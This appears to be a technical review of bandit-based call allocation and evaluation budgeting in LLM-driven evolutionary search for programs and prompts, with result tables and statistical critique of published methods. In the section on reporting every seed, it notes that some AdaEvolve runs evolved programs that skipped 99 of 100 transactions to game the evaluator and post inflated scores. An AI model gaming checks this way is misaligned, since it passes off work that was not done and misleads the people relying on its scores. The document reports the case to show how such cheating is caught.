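| Task | Model | Greedy | Best island system | Random | Rotation | Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | Qwen3-8B | 0.999 ± 0.001 | 0.999 ± 0.000 | 0.996 ± 0.006 | 0.997 ± 0.012 | 1.000 ± 0.017 |
| Circle packing | Qwen3-14B | 0.980 ± 0.006 | 0.998 ± 0.000 | 0.996 ± 0.009 | 0.997 ± 0.007 | 1.000 ± 0.014 |
| Circle packing | Llama | 0.843 ± 0.050 | 0.831 ± 0.036 | 0.933 ± 0.062 | 0.931 ± 0.080 | 0.953 ± 0.071 |
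| MinMaxDist | Qwen3-8B | 0.960 ± 0.004 | 0.956 ± 0.014 | 0.970 ± 0.012 | 0.960 ± 0.007 | 0.960 ± 0.004 |
| MinMaxDist | Qwen3-14B | 0.982 ± 0.006 | 0.995 ± 0.001 | 0.996 ± 0.032 | 0.996 ± 0.035 | 0.998 ± 0.016 |
| MinMaxDist | Llama | 0.842 ± 0.022 | 0.725 ± 0.045 | 0.904 ± 0.108 | 0.951 ± 0.107 | 0.863 ± 0.096 |
| Heilbronn | Qwen3-8B | 0.678 ± 0.072 | 0.738 ± 0.037 | 0.715 ± 0.050 | 0.715 ± 0.047 | 0.874 ± 0.174 |
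| Heilbronn | Llama | 0.254 ± 0.076 | 0.151 ± 0.044 | 0.168 ± 0.115 | 0.202 ± 0.094 | 0.439 ± 0.213 |

### Several runs or adaptive choice

BaSE could beat a single run for two reasons: it has ten chances of a good start, and it learns which trajectories deserve more calls. Rotation has the ten starts without the learning, so it separates the two effects. Averaging over the eight rows gives these means:

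| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Best island system in each row | 0.799 |
| Greedy | 0.817 |
| Random | 0.835 |
| Rotation | 0.844 |
| EXP3.P | 0.862 |
| UCB | 0.870 |
| Thompson | 0.886 |
| Best bandit rule in each row | 0.898 |

Rotation's mean is 5.6% higher than that of the best island systems and 3.2% higher than greedy search's. Thompson sampling's mean is 5.0% higher than rotation's. If the rows are independent, Thompson sampling's overall lead over rotation and rotation's lead over greedy search are each about one standard error, so these results do not establish that adaptive choice helps.

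All of Thompson sampling's lead over rotation comes from the Heilbronn task, where it scored 0.874 against 0.715 with Qwen3-8B and 0.439 against 0.202 with Llama. Each difference is about one standard error. Rotation scored higher on MinMaxDist with Llama, 0.951 against 0.863, and the two methods nearly tied in the other five rows.

Xing and colleagues' headline gain of 12.3%, which compares the last row of the table with the first, uses whichever bandit rule did best on each combination of model and task. Someone starting a new search has to choose a rule beforehand, and with Thompson sampling throughout, the gain is 10.9%. Picking the best rule afterwards also favours lucky results. If three equally good rules had independent results with the same standard error, the highest result would be about 0.85 standard errors too high on average. On the Heilbronn task with Llama, where the rules'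 standard errors range from 0.12 to 0.21, that excess would be at least 0.1.

Bandits did not outperform random allocation in every test, even when any bandit rule could be chosen. On MinMaxDist with Qwen3-8B, random allocation scored 0.970, while the best bandit rule scored 0.966.

A second choice inflates the scores further. At each step a trajectory can generate one child from its parent or several, and this number, the breadth, appears to differ between rows of the main results. The appendix gives the scores for fixed breadths. Their means over the same eight combinations are:

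| Children per step | One greedy run | Thompson over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.722 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 0.721 | 0.814 |
| 4 | 0.743 | 0.797 |
| 8 | 0.721 | 0.826 |

At every breadth, Thompson sampling over ten runs has a higher mean score than one greedy run, but the mean is always well below the 0.886 in the main results. Someone who must set the breadth in advance should expect a mean nearer 0.8. The best breadth can depend on the model. On the Heilbronn task, Thompson sampling scored highest at breadth 2 with Qwen3-8B and at breadth 4 with Llama. At breadth 4, Qwen3-8B scored 0.328, compared with 0.550 for greedy search. The appendix does not include rotation, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the benefit comes from having ten starts and how much comes from learning.

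The standard errors also cast doubt on the central figures. The record packing scores about 1.0004, so ten runs that average 1.0003 must all be very close to that limit, and their standard error could be at most about 0.0001. Xing and colleagues report standard errors of 0.017 and 0.014 for the two Thompson results with this mean. UCB and rotation also have the same score to four decimal places in four of the eight rows. Both oddities would make sense if the central figures came from one shared set of ten trajectories and the errors were estimated by resampling it. The comparison would then rest on much less independent evidence than ten separate repetitions of each allocator.

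### When allocation adds little

Combining BaSE with a stronger search method did not reliably help. When each trajectory used ShinkaEvolve's way of choosing parents, Thompson sampling beat a single ShinkaEvolve run in only three of the eight combinations. Thompson sampling averaged 0.790, and the single run averaged 0.793. An island system already keeps several lines of search, so adding parallel runs may help it less.

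The model and the prompt limit what any allocator can achieve. With OpenEvolve and Llama, no Heilbronn run produced a valid arrangement in 512 calls, so moving calls between such runs would not help. ShinkaEvolve's prompt for this task warns that three points in a line give a score of zero, and adding a warning like this may help more than improving the allocator. BaSE used OpenEvolve's prompt, which has no such warning.

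*From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence that good prompts help. Its method gives a language model strong existing algorithms as examples and uses a very simple search, which keeps one program and replaces it only when a child program does better. The method had the best average rank in five of six settings against six other methods, some with much more elaborate search strategies.

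### How soon the runs reach a good score

An allocator may save calls even if it doesn't raise the final score. Xing and colleagues recorded the generation by which 90% of resampled runs had reached a given score. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-8B, with a dash where a method never met that criterion.

| Task | Score | Greedy | ShinkaEvolve | Random | UCB | Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
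| Circle packing | 0.95 | 152 | 45 | 56 | 16 | 16 |
| Circle packing | 0.99 | 359 | 73 | 138 | 85 | 85 |
| Circle packing | 0.999 | – | – | – | – | 327 |
| MinMaxDist | 0.80 | 212 | 71 | 26 | 8 | 8 |
| MinMaxDist | 0.95 | 485 | – | 132 | 92 | 106 |
| Heilbronn | 0.50 | – | 201 | 92 | 60 | 74 |
| Heilbronn | 0.70 | – | – | 367 | 125 | 101 |

Xing and colleagues calculate that Thompson sampling needed about 40% fewer generations than random allocation. Some of this reduction cannot be due to learning, because UCB and Thompson sampling reached 0.80 on MinMaxDist after eight generations, before they could have tried all ten trajectories once. They probably beat random allocation there because they tried a new trajectory each time, while random allocation sometimes repeated one. Rotation would have the same advantage, but the time-to-threshold results don't include it.

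The later thresholds are better evidence. On the Heilbronn task, Thompson sampling reached 0.70 after 101 generations and random allocation after 367. But with Qwen3-14B on circle packing, Thompson sampling took 295 generations to reach 0.99, while random allocation took 137 and UCB took 60. With Llama on MinMaxDist, a single greedy run reached 0.70 in 215 generations, sooner than any allocator.

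### How many runs to keep

More trajectories make a good start more likely but leave fewer calls for improving each one. Xing and colleagues tested pools of 2 to 50 with one child per step. For Thompson sampling, the mean scores over the eight combinations were:

| Trajectories | Calls each in an even split | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 0.775 |
| 5 | 102 | 0.812 |
| 10 | 51 | 0.814 |
| 20 | 26 | 0.817 |
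| 50 | 10 | 0.764 |

Any number of trajectories from 5 to 20 worked about equally well. With two, Qwen3-8B scored 0.717 on MinMaxDist, compared with 0.960 with ten, probably because both trajectories started poorly. With 50, its circle-packing score fell from 0.997 to 0.687. These runs had a budget of 512 calls, so 5 to 20 trajectories meant about 26 to 102 calls each. At the same number of calls per trajectory, a run of 200 calls would use about two to eight trajectories.

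### Moving calls between islands

BaSE rewards a trajectory for high scores even if it has stopped improving. For example, it gives higher rewards to a trajectory whose children keep scoring 0.96 without beating its best than to one that has risen from 0.85 to 0.90 and is still improving.

Cemri, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AdaEvolve*, instead reward improvement. Their arms are the islands of one search. When island $k$ raises its best score from $f_k$ to $f'$, its reward is

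$$r = \frac{f' - f_k}{f_{\text{best}}},$$

where $f_{\text{best}}$ is the best score on any island. Dividing by the island's own best would favour weak islands. An island that rises from 1 to 1.5 would earn 0.5, while one that rises from 100 to 110 would earn only 0.1. Dividing both gains by 100 gives 0.005 and 0.1.

Some bias towards weak islands remains because they have more room to improve. On the circle task, if the best packing on any island is 2.6, another island that rises from 2.0 to 2.4 earns a reward of 0.15, while raising the 2.6 packing by 0.001 earns only 0.0004.

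AdaEvolve discounts old rewards and picks the island with the highest

$$\frac{R_k}{V_k} + \sqrt{2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_k}},$$

where $R_k$ and $V_k$ are the discounted total reward and trial count, $n_k$ is the ordinary trial count and $N$ is the total number of trials. When no island is making progress, AdaEvolve adds a new one, starting from a random program in the archive.

*AdaEvolve* (2026), a blog post by SkyDiscover's developers, reports the effect of removing each adaptive part. Without adaptive island selection, the search rotates through the islands.

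| Version | Circle packing | Signal processing |
|---|---|---|
| Full AdaEvolve | 2.629 ± 0.003 | 0.718 ± 0.019 |
| Rotation between islands | 2.618 ± 0.005 | 0.619 ± 0.054 |
| No adaptive exploration within islands | 2.591 ± 0.048 | 0.681 ± 0.021 |
| No new strategies when progress stalls | 2.521 ± 0.028 | 0.548 ± 0.011 |

The ± values are standard deviations. If each comes from three seeds, the bandit's lead over rotation is about three standard errors on both tasks, which makes this stronger evidence for adaptive choice than the BaSE results. Removing the new strategies hurt results more than replacing the bandit with rotation did. These strategies are suggestions, such as using a particular numerical optimiser, that a separate language model writes after reading the failed attempts.

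Learning which island is best may contribute little to the advantage over rotation, judging from the selection formula. After 100 trials split evenly between two islands, each has an exploration bonus of about 0.43, and one more trial lowers an island's bonus by about 0.004. Improving a packing of 2.63 by 0.001 adds at most 0.0004 to its score. The bonus therefore determines almost every choice, and the islands alternate except after a large improvement.

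Adding a new island makes a bigger difference. If two islands have had 30 trials each, a third starts with a much larger bonus and gets roughly the next 30 trials, whereas rotation would give it only ten of them. Like other arms that improve with use, a new island could benefit from a block of consecutive trials, which could help it get past its crude early programs. A fixed schedule could do the same by giving every new island 30 trials before returning to rotation.

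To decide when to add islands, AdaEvolve treats an island as stalled when a running average of its squared relative gains is at most 0.02. That average can exceed 0.02 only after a gain of more than 14%, but on the circle task even the important step from 2.54 to 2.61 is a gain of less than 3%. Taken literally, the rule would count every island as stalled for most of the run. A designer who copies it should lower the threshold or set a minimum wait between new islands.

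## Deciding how often to re-test noisy candidates

When the evaluator is noisy, the loop must decide when to re-test stored candidates as well as what to generate next. A prompt scored on one sample of questions would get a different score on another, and a web design's sign-up rate depends on which visitors see it. Each repeat uses up a test that could have gone to a new candidate.

### The winner's curse

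Suppose 50 candidates all have a true score of 0.70 and a single test has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 50 normal draws is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so after one test each, the top score is about 0.92, which is 0.22 too high. This overestimate, called the winner's curse, distorts the search as well as the final report, because the loop breeds new candidates from one that was merely lucky. A later candidate with a true score of 0.80 would beat that score in only about 12% of single tests, so a bandit that rewards new records would rarely reward the arm that produced it.

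If the candidates really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model the true scores as normal with standard deviation $s$ and the noise as normal with standard deviation $e$. When the candidates' errors are independent, the winner's true lead over the average candidate is expected to be $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ times its measured lead. This makes it possible to compare ways of spending 50 tests when $e = 0.1$:

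| Candidates | Tests each | True lead of the winner, $s = 0.05$ | True lead of the winner, $s = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.057 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.057 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.049 | 0.23 |

A few repeat tests help slightly when the candidates are similar. When the candidates differ widely, each repeat does more harm than good, because that test could have gone to a new candidate that might be much better. Testing each candidate once works about as well as testing it twice when $s$ and $e$ are about equal.

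### Finding the best candidate within a budget

Equal testing gives every candidate the same number of tests and picks the highest average. It spends as much on hopeless candidates as on close rivals. Successive halving avoids this by dropping the worse half after each round. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, give the rule for $n$ candidates and $B$ tests. There are $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ rounds, and in a round with $m$ candidates left, each gets

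$$\left\lfloor \frac{B}{m\,\lceil\log_2 n\rceil} \right\rfloor$$

more tests. With 16 candidates and 128 tests, every round uses 32 tests:

| Round | Candidates | New tests each | Total tests each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 30 |

Equal testing would give each of the 16 candidates eight tests. Suppose the noise is 0.1, the best candidate leads one rival by 0.05, and the other 14 are at least 0.5 behind. Equal testing then picks the best candidate about 84% of the time. Halving almost always keeps the two leaders until the final round and, with 30 tests each, picks the best about 97% of the time.

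Halving helps less when no candidate is clearly bad. If the best candidate leads all 15 others by 0.1, it has a 9% chance of being eliminated in the first round, when each candidate's average comes from two tests. Later rounds add to that risk. By comparison, equal testing picks the wrong candidate about 17% of the time.

The designer must also decide how many candidates to start with. A budget of 128 tests could start 16 candidates on two tests each, eight on five, or four on 16. Hyperband hedges against a bad choice by running successive halving several times with different splits like these. *Hyperband* (2016) gives a bound on the number of tests needed to find a candidate in the top fraction $q$. The bound can hold even when there are far more candidates than tests, which suits a loop that can always generate more candidates.

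Racing drops a candidate only when a statistical test shows that it is worse. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) describes the usual form, in which all surviving candidates face the same growing set of test cases. The confidence intervals can be very wide. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of

$$\hat\mu \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4nT^2/\delta)}{2T}}$$

after $T$ tests, valid for all $n$ candidates and all $T$ at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 16 candidates, eight tests each and $\delta = 0.05$, this is ±0.84, so a race with 128 tests would probably eliminate nobody. Even 300 tests each give ±0.18.

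Testing two prompts on the same questions measures the difference between them more precisely than testing them on separate questions. If their results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, using the same questions reduces the variance of the difference between their averages by 60%. *CAPO* (2025), an evolutionary prompt optimiser, notes that the racing package irace offers a paired t-test for this purpose.

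Upper-confidence rules instead choose one test at a time. UCB-E, a variant of the rule described earlier, tests the candidate with the highest $\hat\mu_k + \sqrt{a/n_k}$, where $a$ controls exploration, and at the end returns the candidate with the highest average. A related rule, LUCB, tests the current leader and its strongest challenger, according to *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026).

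### Web designs and visitors

*Enhancing Evolutionary Conversion Rate Optimization via Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2018) is an early full example of re-testing inside an evolutionary loop. The system evolves web pages to raise the conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy or register. Each design is an arm, and showing it to one visitor is a test that returns 1 if the visitor converts and 0 otherwise.

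Qiu and Miikkulainen simulated an evolutionary search with 20 designs and 10,000 visits per generation. Splitting the visits equally would give each design 500, so a conversion rate of 5% would have a standard error of about one percentage point. That is as large as the biggest effect any single choice, such as a button colour, could have in the simulator. They instead let a bandit distribute the visits within each generation, computed each design's fitness from those visits, and bred the next generation from the best designs.

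Over 500 simulated runs, Thompson sampling and successive rejects (which drops one arm at a time) significantly outperformed equal traffic, finding better designs and converting more visitors during the search. Less accurate scores for poor designs did little harm, because those designs rarely became parents. UCB1 behaved much like equal traffic because its exploration bonus was larger than any design's conversion rate. After 500 visits to each of 20 designs, the bonus is about 0.19, while the best possible design has a conversion rate of 0.085.

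To choose the winner, Qiu and Miikkulainen kept the best designs from all generations in a pool of 20 and ran successive rejects on it with 10,000 new visits. Under this method, the first design is dropped after each has received 162 visits, and the last two receive 1,611 each in total. The method ignores results from before this run, so the lucky scores that brought some designs into the pool don't affect the final choice.

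This version found significantly better winners than equal traffic or a bandit without the final phase, even though those methods received 11,000 visits per generation instead of 10,000. By generation 15, it had used 160,000 visits and they had used 165,000. But it also replaced every design in each generation, while the others carried their top designs forward, so the final tests may not explain the whole gain. The simulator also kept each design's conversion rate constant, and real conversion rates may change over time.

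### Prompts and questions

Prompt selection has the same structure, with each test running a prompt on one question. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023) treated choosing which prompts to keep as a search for the best arms. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on 30 prompts with 150 calls, an average of five per prompt. On 12 tasks, the prompts chosen by successive halving were on average 15% more accurate, in relative terms, than those chosen by equal testing. With GPT-3.5, the advantage of successive halving over UCB was 5%. Its advantage over equal testing shrank as the budget grew, and at 30 tests per prompt all methods did about equally well.

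Shi and colleagues also tested selection in a loop where a language model criticised earlier prompts and wrote ten new ones in each of three rounds. Continuous rejects, which can drop a prompt after any test, beat UCB on nine of the 12 tasks, lost on two and tied on one. Mean accuracy rose from 64% to 69%. A method that also predicted a prompt's accuracy from its wording reached 73%. The researchers did not try testing every prompt equally often in the loop, so the results do not show how much adaptive testing helped there.

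Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, choose both the candidate and the question. Their candidates are prompts or models with particular settings, and the results form a table with one row per candidate and one column per question. The low-rank version of their method assumes that a few patterns explain most of the table. With a single exact pattern, 988 results would be enough to fill in a table of 205 prompts and 784 questions, which has 160,720 cells. Real tables are less regular, so the method proceeds in steps:

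1. Test a random 5% of the cells.
2. Fit 64 low-rank models, each to a different random part of the results, and average their predictions for the missing cells.
3. Pick the candidate with the highest predicted average plus a bonus for disagreement between the models.
4. Test it on the question where the models disagree most, and refit.

On six data sets, the better of UCB-E and the low-rank method usually found the best candidate with 5% to 15% of the evaluations needed for full testing. On one comparison of 153 language models, both needed 8%, while methods that tested at random needed 80% to 90%. Plain UCB-E was slightly better when the best candidate was easy to identify. When candidates were close, the low-rank method needed about ten percentage points less than UCB-E.

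These savings were measured in experiments. Zhou and colleagues also give a lower bound on UCB-E's probability of success, but for the sizes and difficulty values of their data sets, the bound is below zero even at the full budget, so it guarantees nothing. The experiments also used a fixed set of candidates, whereas a search loop keeps adding new ones.

### Tests inside language-model loops

*Feedback Over Form* (2026), which evolved code-writing pipelines, shows the winner's curse. Scores from single runs fell by 5% to 7% when the researchers averaged five runs. Gideoni and colleagues suggest testing every candidate briefly, then re-testing the top 20% with a larger test. They estimate that this takes half as much testing as giving every candidate the larger test.

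Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, provide the most direct test. They used ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve to evolve programs that organise an agent's language model calls. Each run had 80 proposals and 300 tasks for scoring them. Their method, EvalAlloc, works as follows:

1. Test the first ten candidates on all 300 tasks.
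2. Select 54 tasks on which those candidates' results vary most.
3. Test each later candidate on these 54 tasks and six others, and use a statistical model to predict its other 240 results.
4. After the search, test the candidates on 30, 60, 120 and finally all 300 tasks, keeping 30, 15, 8 and then 1. Reuse earlier results wherever possible.

The table shows mean accuracy on new tasks over four benchmarks with three seeds each. Cost is the share of all possible tests.

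| Testing plan | ShinkaEvolve | Cost | AdaEvolve | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 50.4% | 0% | 59.1% | 0% |
| Halving after a search without scores | 67.8% | 22% | 64.0% | 23% |
| Random half of the tasks | 69.1% | 42% | 68.9% | 49% |
| Cascade | 69.5% | 47% | 70.1% | 56% |
| All tasks | 69.7% | 84% | 70.9% | 99% |
| EvalAlloc | 70.8% | 44% | 72.3% | 46% |

When results from the two systems are combined, EvalAlloc leads full testing by about one standard error, so it probably isn't better, but it uses about half as much testing. It leads random half-testing, which uses a similar amount, by about two standard errors.

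Without the final re-tests, accuracy with ShinkaEvolve fell on all four benchmarks, by 1.7 percentage points on average. But Luo and colleagues did not try dividing the same number of final tests equally among the leading candidates, so their benefit may come from more testing rather than from halving.

Testing candidates on shared tasks also helped. When Luo and colleagues replayed fully tested runs, they ordered 73% of close pairs correctly using 60 selected tasks that were mostly the same for both candidates, compared with 63% using a separate random sample of 60 tasks for each.

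Hu and Tang provide evidence on the trade-off between repeats and new candidates. They ran GEPA, an optimiser that evolves prompts, with 2,250 tests on a question-classification task. Scoring on 16 questions allowed a pool of 91 candidates, while scoring on 256 allowed nine. The true accuracy gains were similar, at 18.5 and 19.0 percentage points respectively. But GEPA's own scores overstated the gain by 26.5 points with 16 questions and understated it by 1.9 points with 256.

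A designer who needs an unbiased estimate of the gain can therefore search with small tests and measure the result separately. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 questions, testing the starting prompt and a late one on 64 unused questions used a tenth of the search budget. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

Stricter rules for accepting a new candidate were less useful. *PACE* (2026) keeps comparing a challenger with the current best on the same questions until the evidence is strong enough. Hu and Tang point out that the method's error guarantee fails if the loop first picks the best of several challengers or reuses questions across generations. In their main experiment, three other strict rules did not beat accepting any higher score.

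### When repeats are wasted

If the evaluator is deterministic, a second test returns the same number. In the circle task, for example, the radii of a given packing always have the same sum. The exception is a program that uses random numbers and produces a different packing each time it runs, but the loop can avoid re-testing it by storing the best packing itself.

This waste can be hard to notice when the set of questions is fixed. If the model's answers do not vary, asking the same 16 questions again adds no information. The score is still a noisy estimate of accuracy on other questions, and only new questions reduce that error.

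Repeats are also wasteful when the noise is small compared with the differences between candidates. Gideoni and colleagues found that scores on a set of hard optimisation problems were stable enough to make a cascade unnecessary. A designer can check whether the noise is small by testing ten varied candidates twice each. Half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the noise variance, and subtracting this from the variance of single scores estimates the variance of the candidates' true scores. If the noise variance is smaller than the variance of the true scores, the loop should normally test each candidate once and repeat tests only for the leaders at the end.

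## Testing a bandit against a fixed schedule

A fair test of a bandit compares two versions of the same search that differ only in the rule for choosing the arm. The published experiments on CausalEvolve and ExpEvolve lack this comparison, so they do not show how much the bandits contribute. The comparison takes little programming, because uniform choice is a single call to a random-number generator. Most of the resources go to running both versions enough times to compare them reliably.

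### Keeping everything else the same

The bandit and the fixed schedule need the same arms, prompts, models, starting program, evaluator, batch size and budget, because a difference in any of these can hide the effect of the selection rule. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on the circle task three times with its default prompt, which contains expert hints such as putting larger circles near the centre. All three runs reached the system's published score. With a prompt that contained little expert knowledge, only one run in three reached it.

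The starting program also matters. *AutoAssumption* (2026) compares several ways of searching for an algorithm. After ten designs, OpenEvolve averaged 79.7 and a language model working from scratch averaged 71.4. But OpenEvolve began with an existing algorithm, and its first design was already 21 points ahead, so the final gap is weak evidence about the search method.

Starting both versions from the same archive removes much of the luck from the comparison. *AgentDiscover* uses this design to test written advice for its agent. It copies a run's database and files at a checkpoint, adds the advice to one copy and lets both continue. To test a bandit, a designer could copy a run after 60 trials and continue one copy with the bandit and the other with uniform choice. This shows whether the learned preferences are useful, but only complete runs can show whether learning them was worth the trials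 it took.

### Four schedules to compare with

Each comparison answers a different question:

- Uniform random choice shows whether learning from rewards helps at all.
- Rotation avoids the accidental imbalances of random choice. If a bandit beats uniform choice but not rotation, its advantage may come from trying every arm early.
- The best single arm, chosen in hindsight, shows how much a perfect choice at the start would have gained.
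- A schedule tuned on other tasks shows whether learning during the run beats what the designer could have known beforehand.

The first and third comparisons together show what share of the possible gain the bandit achieves. If uniform choice averages 2.610, the bandit 2.616 and the best arm 2.625, the bandit achieves 0.006 of a possible 0.015, or 40%.

To avoid the winner's curse, the designer should pick the best arm on one set of seeds and measure it on another. A bandit can do better than any one arm used alone, because one arm may produce the parents that another improves.

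The designer can set the tuned schedule's weights or phases on all tasks but one, test it on the remaining task, and repeat this for each task. The designer needs to tune the bandit's exploration bonus and window in the same way. Otherwise, the comparison favours whichever method received more tuning.

A useful additional test is a replay, which repeats the exact sequence of arms the bandit chose in one seed in a run with another seed. The replay keeps the proportions and timing of the bandit's choices but does not adapt to the new run's results. If it does as well as the bandit, the designer can use that sequence as a fixed schedule and drop the bandit.

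### Counting the cost

When two versions use the same model and similar prompts, counting evaluated candidates is enough, as long as crashed programs count too. If the arms are different models, or if one version makes additional calls to label or summarise programs, the same number of candidates can hide very different costs. Xing and colleagues estimate the computing operations in one call as

$$2P\,(p_{\text{prompt}} - p_{\text{cached}} + p_{\text{out}}),$$

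where $P$ is the number of active parameters in the model and the other terms count tokens in the prompt, in the part of the prompt that the server has already processed, and in the output. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a 10,000-token prompt and a 3,000-token output, a call costs about $2.1\times10^{14}$ operations with an empty cache. If 8,000 prompt tokens are in the cache, it costs $0.8\times10^{14}$.

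A bandit can lose the saving from prompt caching if it changes the prompt at every trial. Servers usually reuse only the part of a prompt before the first change, so the arm's instruction should come at the end.

Money is the best measure of cost when the designer pays a provider for calls, and it lets the test include the cost of running the evaluator. But prices change, so a report stays useful for longer if it also gives the token counts.

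### Reporting every seed

A best score is little help in predicting the next run unless the failed runs are also recorded. Xing and colleagues point out that FunSearch, an earlier program-search system, was reported to succeed in 4 of 140 runs. At that rate, five runs have only a 13% chance of producing at least one success.

The ranking of methods can depend on how many runs each one gets. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three search systems for 200 iterations with 40 seeds each. One task was to plan cheap data transfers between cloud providers. The table shows the expected best score, in thousandths:

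| System | One run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX, a system that rewrites its own selection rules, came last with one run and first with 40. A designer who can do only one run should prefer AdaEvolve here.

If a study publishes every seed's score, readers can calculate the expected best of any smaller number of runs. With $n$ scores sorted from worst, $m_{(1)}$, to best, $m_{(n)}$, the expected best of $k$ runs is

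$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, m_{(i)}.$$

For three runs that scored 2.54, 2.60 and 2.63, the expected best of two is $\tfrac13(2.60) + \tfrac23(2.63) = 2.62$.

Checking individual scores also helps catch cheating. On a task about scheduling database transactions, two of AdaEvolve's 40 seeds produced programs that scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. The evaluator accepted them, and the better one scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. If both scored about that much, they raised AdaEvolve's mean by about 850, which is more than its lead of 511 in mean score.

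### How many trials learning takes

Suppose a designer wants to show that one arm succeeds more often than another. The usual standard is a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of trials needed for each arm is about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true success rates. For rates of 5% and 10%, this is $7.85 \times 0.1375 / 0.0025$, or about 430 trials per arm. A run of 200 candidates has fewer than a quarter of the 860 trials needed for two arms. Larger differences are much easier to detect:

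| Success rates | Trials per arm |
|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 17 |
| 5% and 20% | 72 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |

Continuous rewards require about 16 trials per arm when the means differ by one standard deviation and 63 when they differ by half a standard deviation.

### Gaining before the evidence is conclusive

A bandit can benefit from much weaker evidence, because it only has to choose the better arm more often than chance would. Choosing the worse of two similar arms also reduces the reward only slightly.

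Take the arms with success rates of 5% and 10% and a run of 200 trials. An even split gives 15 successes on average, and the better arm alone gives 20. Suppose a simple rule tries each arm equally often at first, then gives all remaining trials to the arm with more successes and breaks ties at random. The binomial distribution gives these results:

| First trials of each arm | Chance of picking the better arm | Expected successes |
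|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 16.4 |
| 30 | 77% | 16.9 |
| 60 | 85% | 16.4 |

With 30 trials each, the rule has less than a tenth of the data that the significance test needs, yet it achieves 37% of the possible gain. Waiting for 60 trials each makes the choice more reliable but leaves fewer trials to benefit from it.

Confirming this gain takes far more data than obtaining it. Across runs, the number of successes has a standard deviation of about 4 under the even split and 5 under the learning rule. Detecting the average difference of 1.9 successes would take about 90 runs of each version. With three runs of each, the difference has a standard error of 3.7, so a useful bandit would often score lower than the even split.

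The calculation counts successes, which makes sense if later candidates build on them. If the aim is a single rare success, the bandit needs to learn from a reward that occurs more often.

### A direct test with prompt-writing strategies

Ashizawa, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Bandit-Based Prompt Design Strategy Selection Improves Prompt Optimizers*, tested a bandit against a fixed schedule, a comparison that most program-search studies omit. They evolved prompts for 27 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, with three seeds per task. Eleven of the bandit's arms were pieces of advice for rewriting a prompt, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, assigning an expert role or shortening the text. A twelfth arm left the prompt unchanged.

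Each run had 500 trials, or about 42 per arm in an even split. A trial earned a reward of 1 if the new prompt scored higher than all its parents on 50 questions, and 0 otherwise. Thompson sampling learned from these rewards, while a second version chose uniformly. In a third version, the language model that rewrote the prompts saw all 11 pieces of advice and decided which to use. The researchers tested each version in two forms of the prompt optimiser EvoPrompt, one based on differential evolution and one on a genetic algorithm. The table shows mean accuracy on new questions:

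| How the advice is chosen | Differential evolution | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| By the language model | 52.9% | 51.3% |
| Uniformly | 53.9% | 52.9% |
| By Thompson sampling | 55.7% | 53.5% |

Thompson sampling beat uniform choice by 1.8 percentage points with differential evolution and by 0.6 points with the genetic algorithm. These leads are 2.6 and 1.0 standard errors, based on how much the difference varies across tasks. Averaged over both experiments, the lead is 1.2 points, or 2.5 standard errors, so Thompson sampling probably has a small real advantage.

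Most of the improvement came from having advice at all. Choosing advice uniformly already gained 5.4 and 4.5 points over the version with no advice, although some of that gain may come from the additional rewriting step.

With differential evolution, Thompson sampling beat uniform choice on 18 tasks, tied on two and lost on seven. With the genetic algorithm, it won 12, tied one and lost 14. The table shows its lead in percentage points on some of the tasks with the largest gains and losses:

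| Task | Differential evolution | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction, five objects | +12.5 | +1.2 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | +7.0 | +7.0 |
| Movie recommendation | +6.3 | −1.0 |
| Temporal sequences | +5.7 | −0.5 |
| Date understanding | +1.5 | −5.2 |
| Sarcasm detection ("snarks") | −1.0 | −4.7 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | −4.8 | −1.7 |
| Resolving ambiguous pronouns | −4.8 | +7.0 |

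Across all 27 tasks, the gains in the two experiments have a correlation of only 0.06, so a large gain on a task in one experiment is poor evidence that the bandit suits that task.

The language model's choices did worse than uniform choice in both experiments, but this comparison is less well matched. The version using the model's choices rewrote a prompt only half the time, while uniform choice did so in 11 of 12 trials. The model could also apply several pieces of advice at once. It was GPT-4o mini, which is far weaker than current models.

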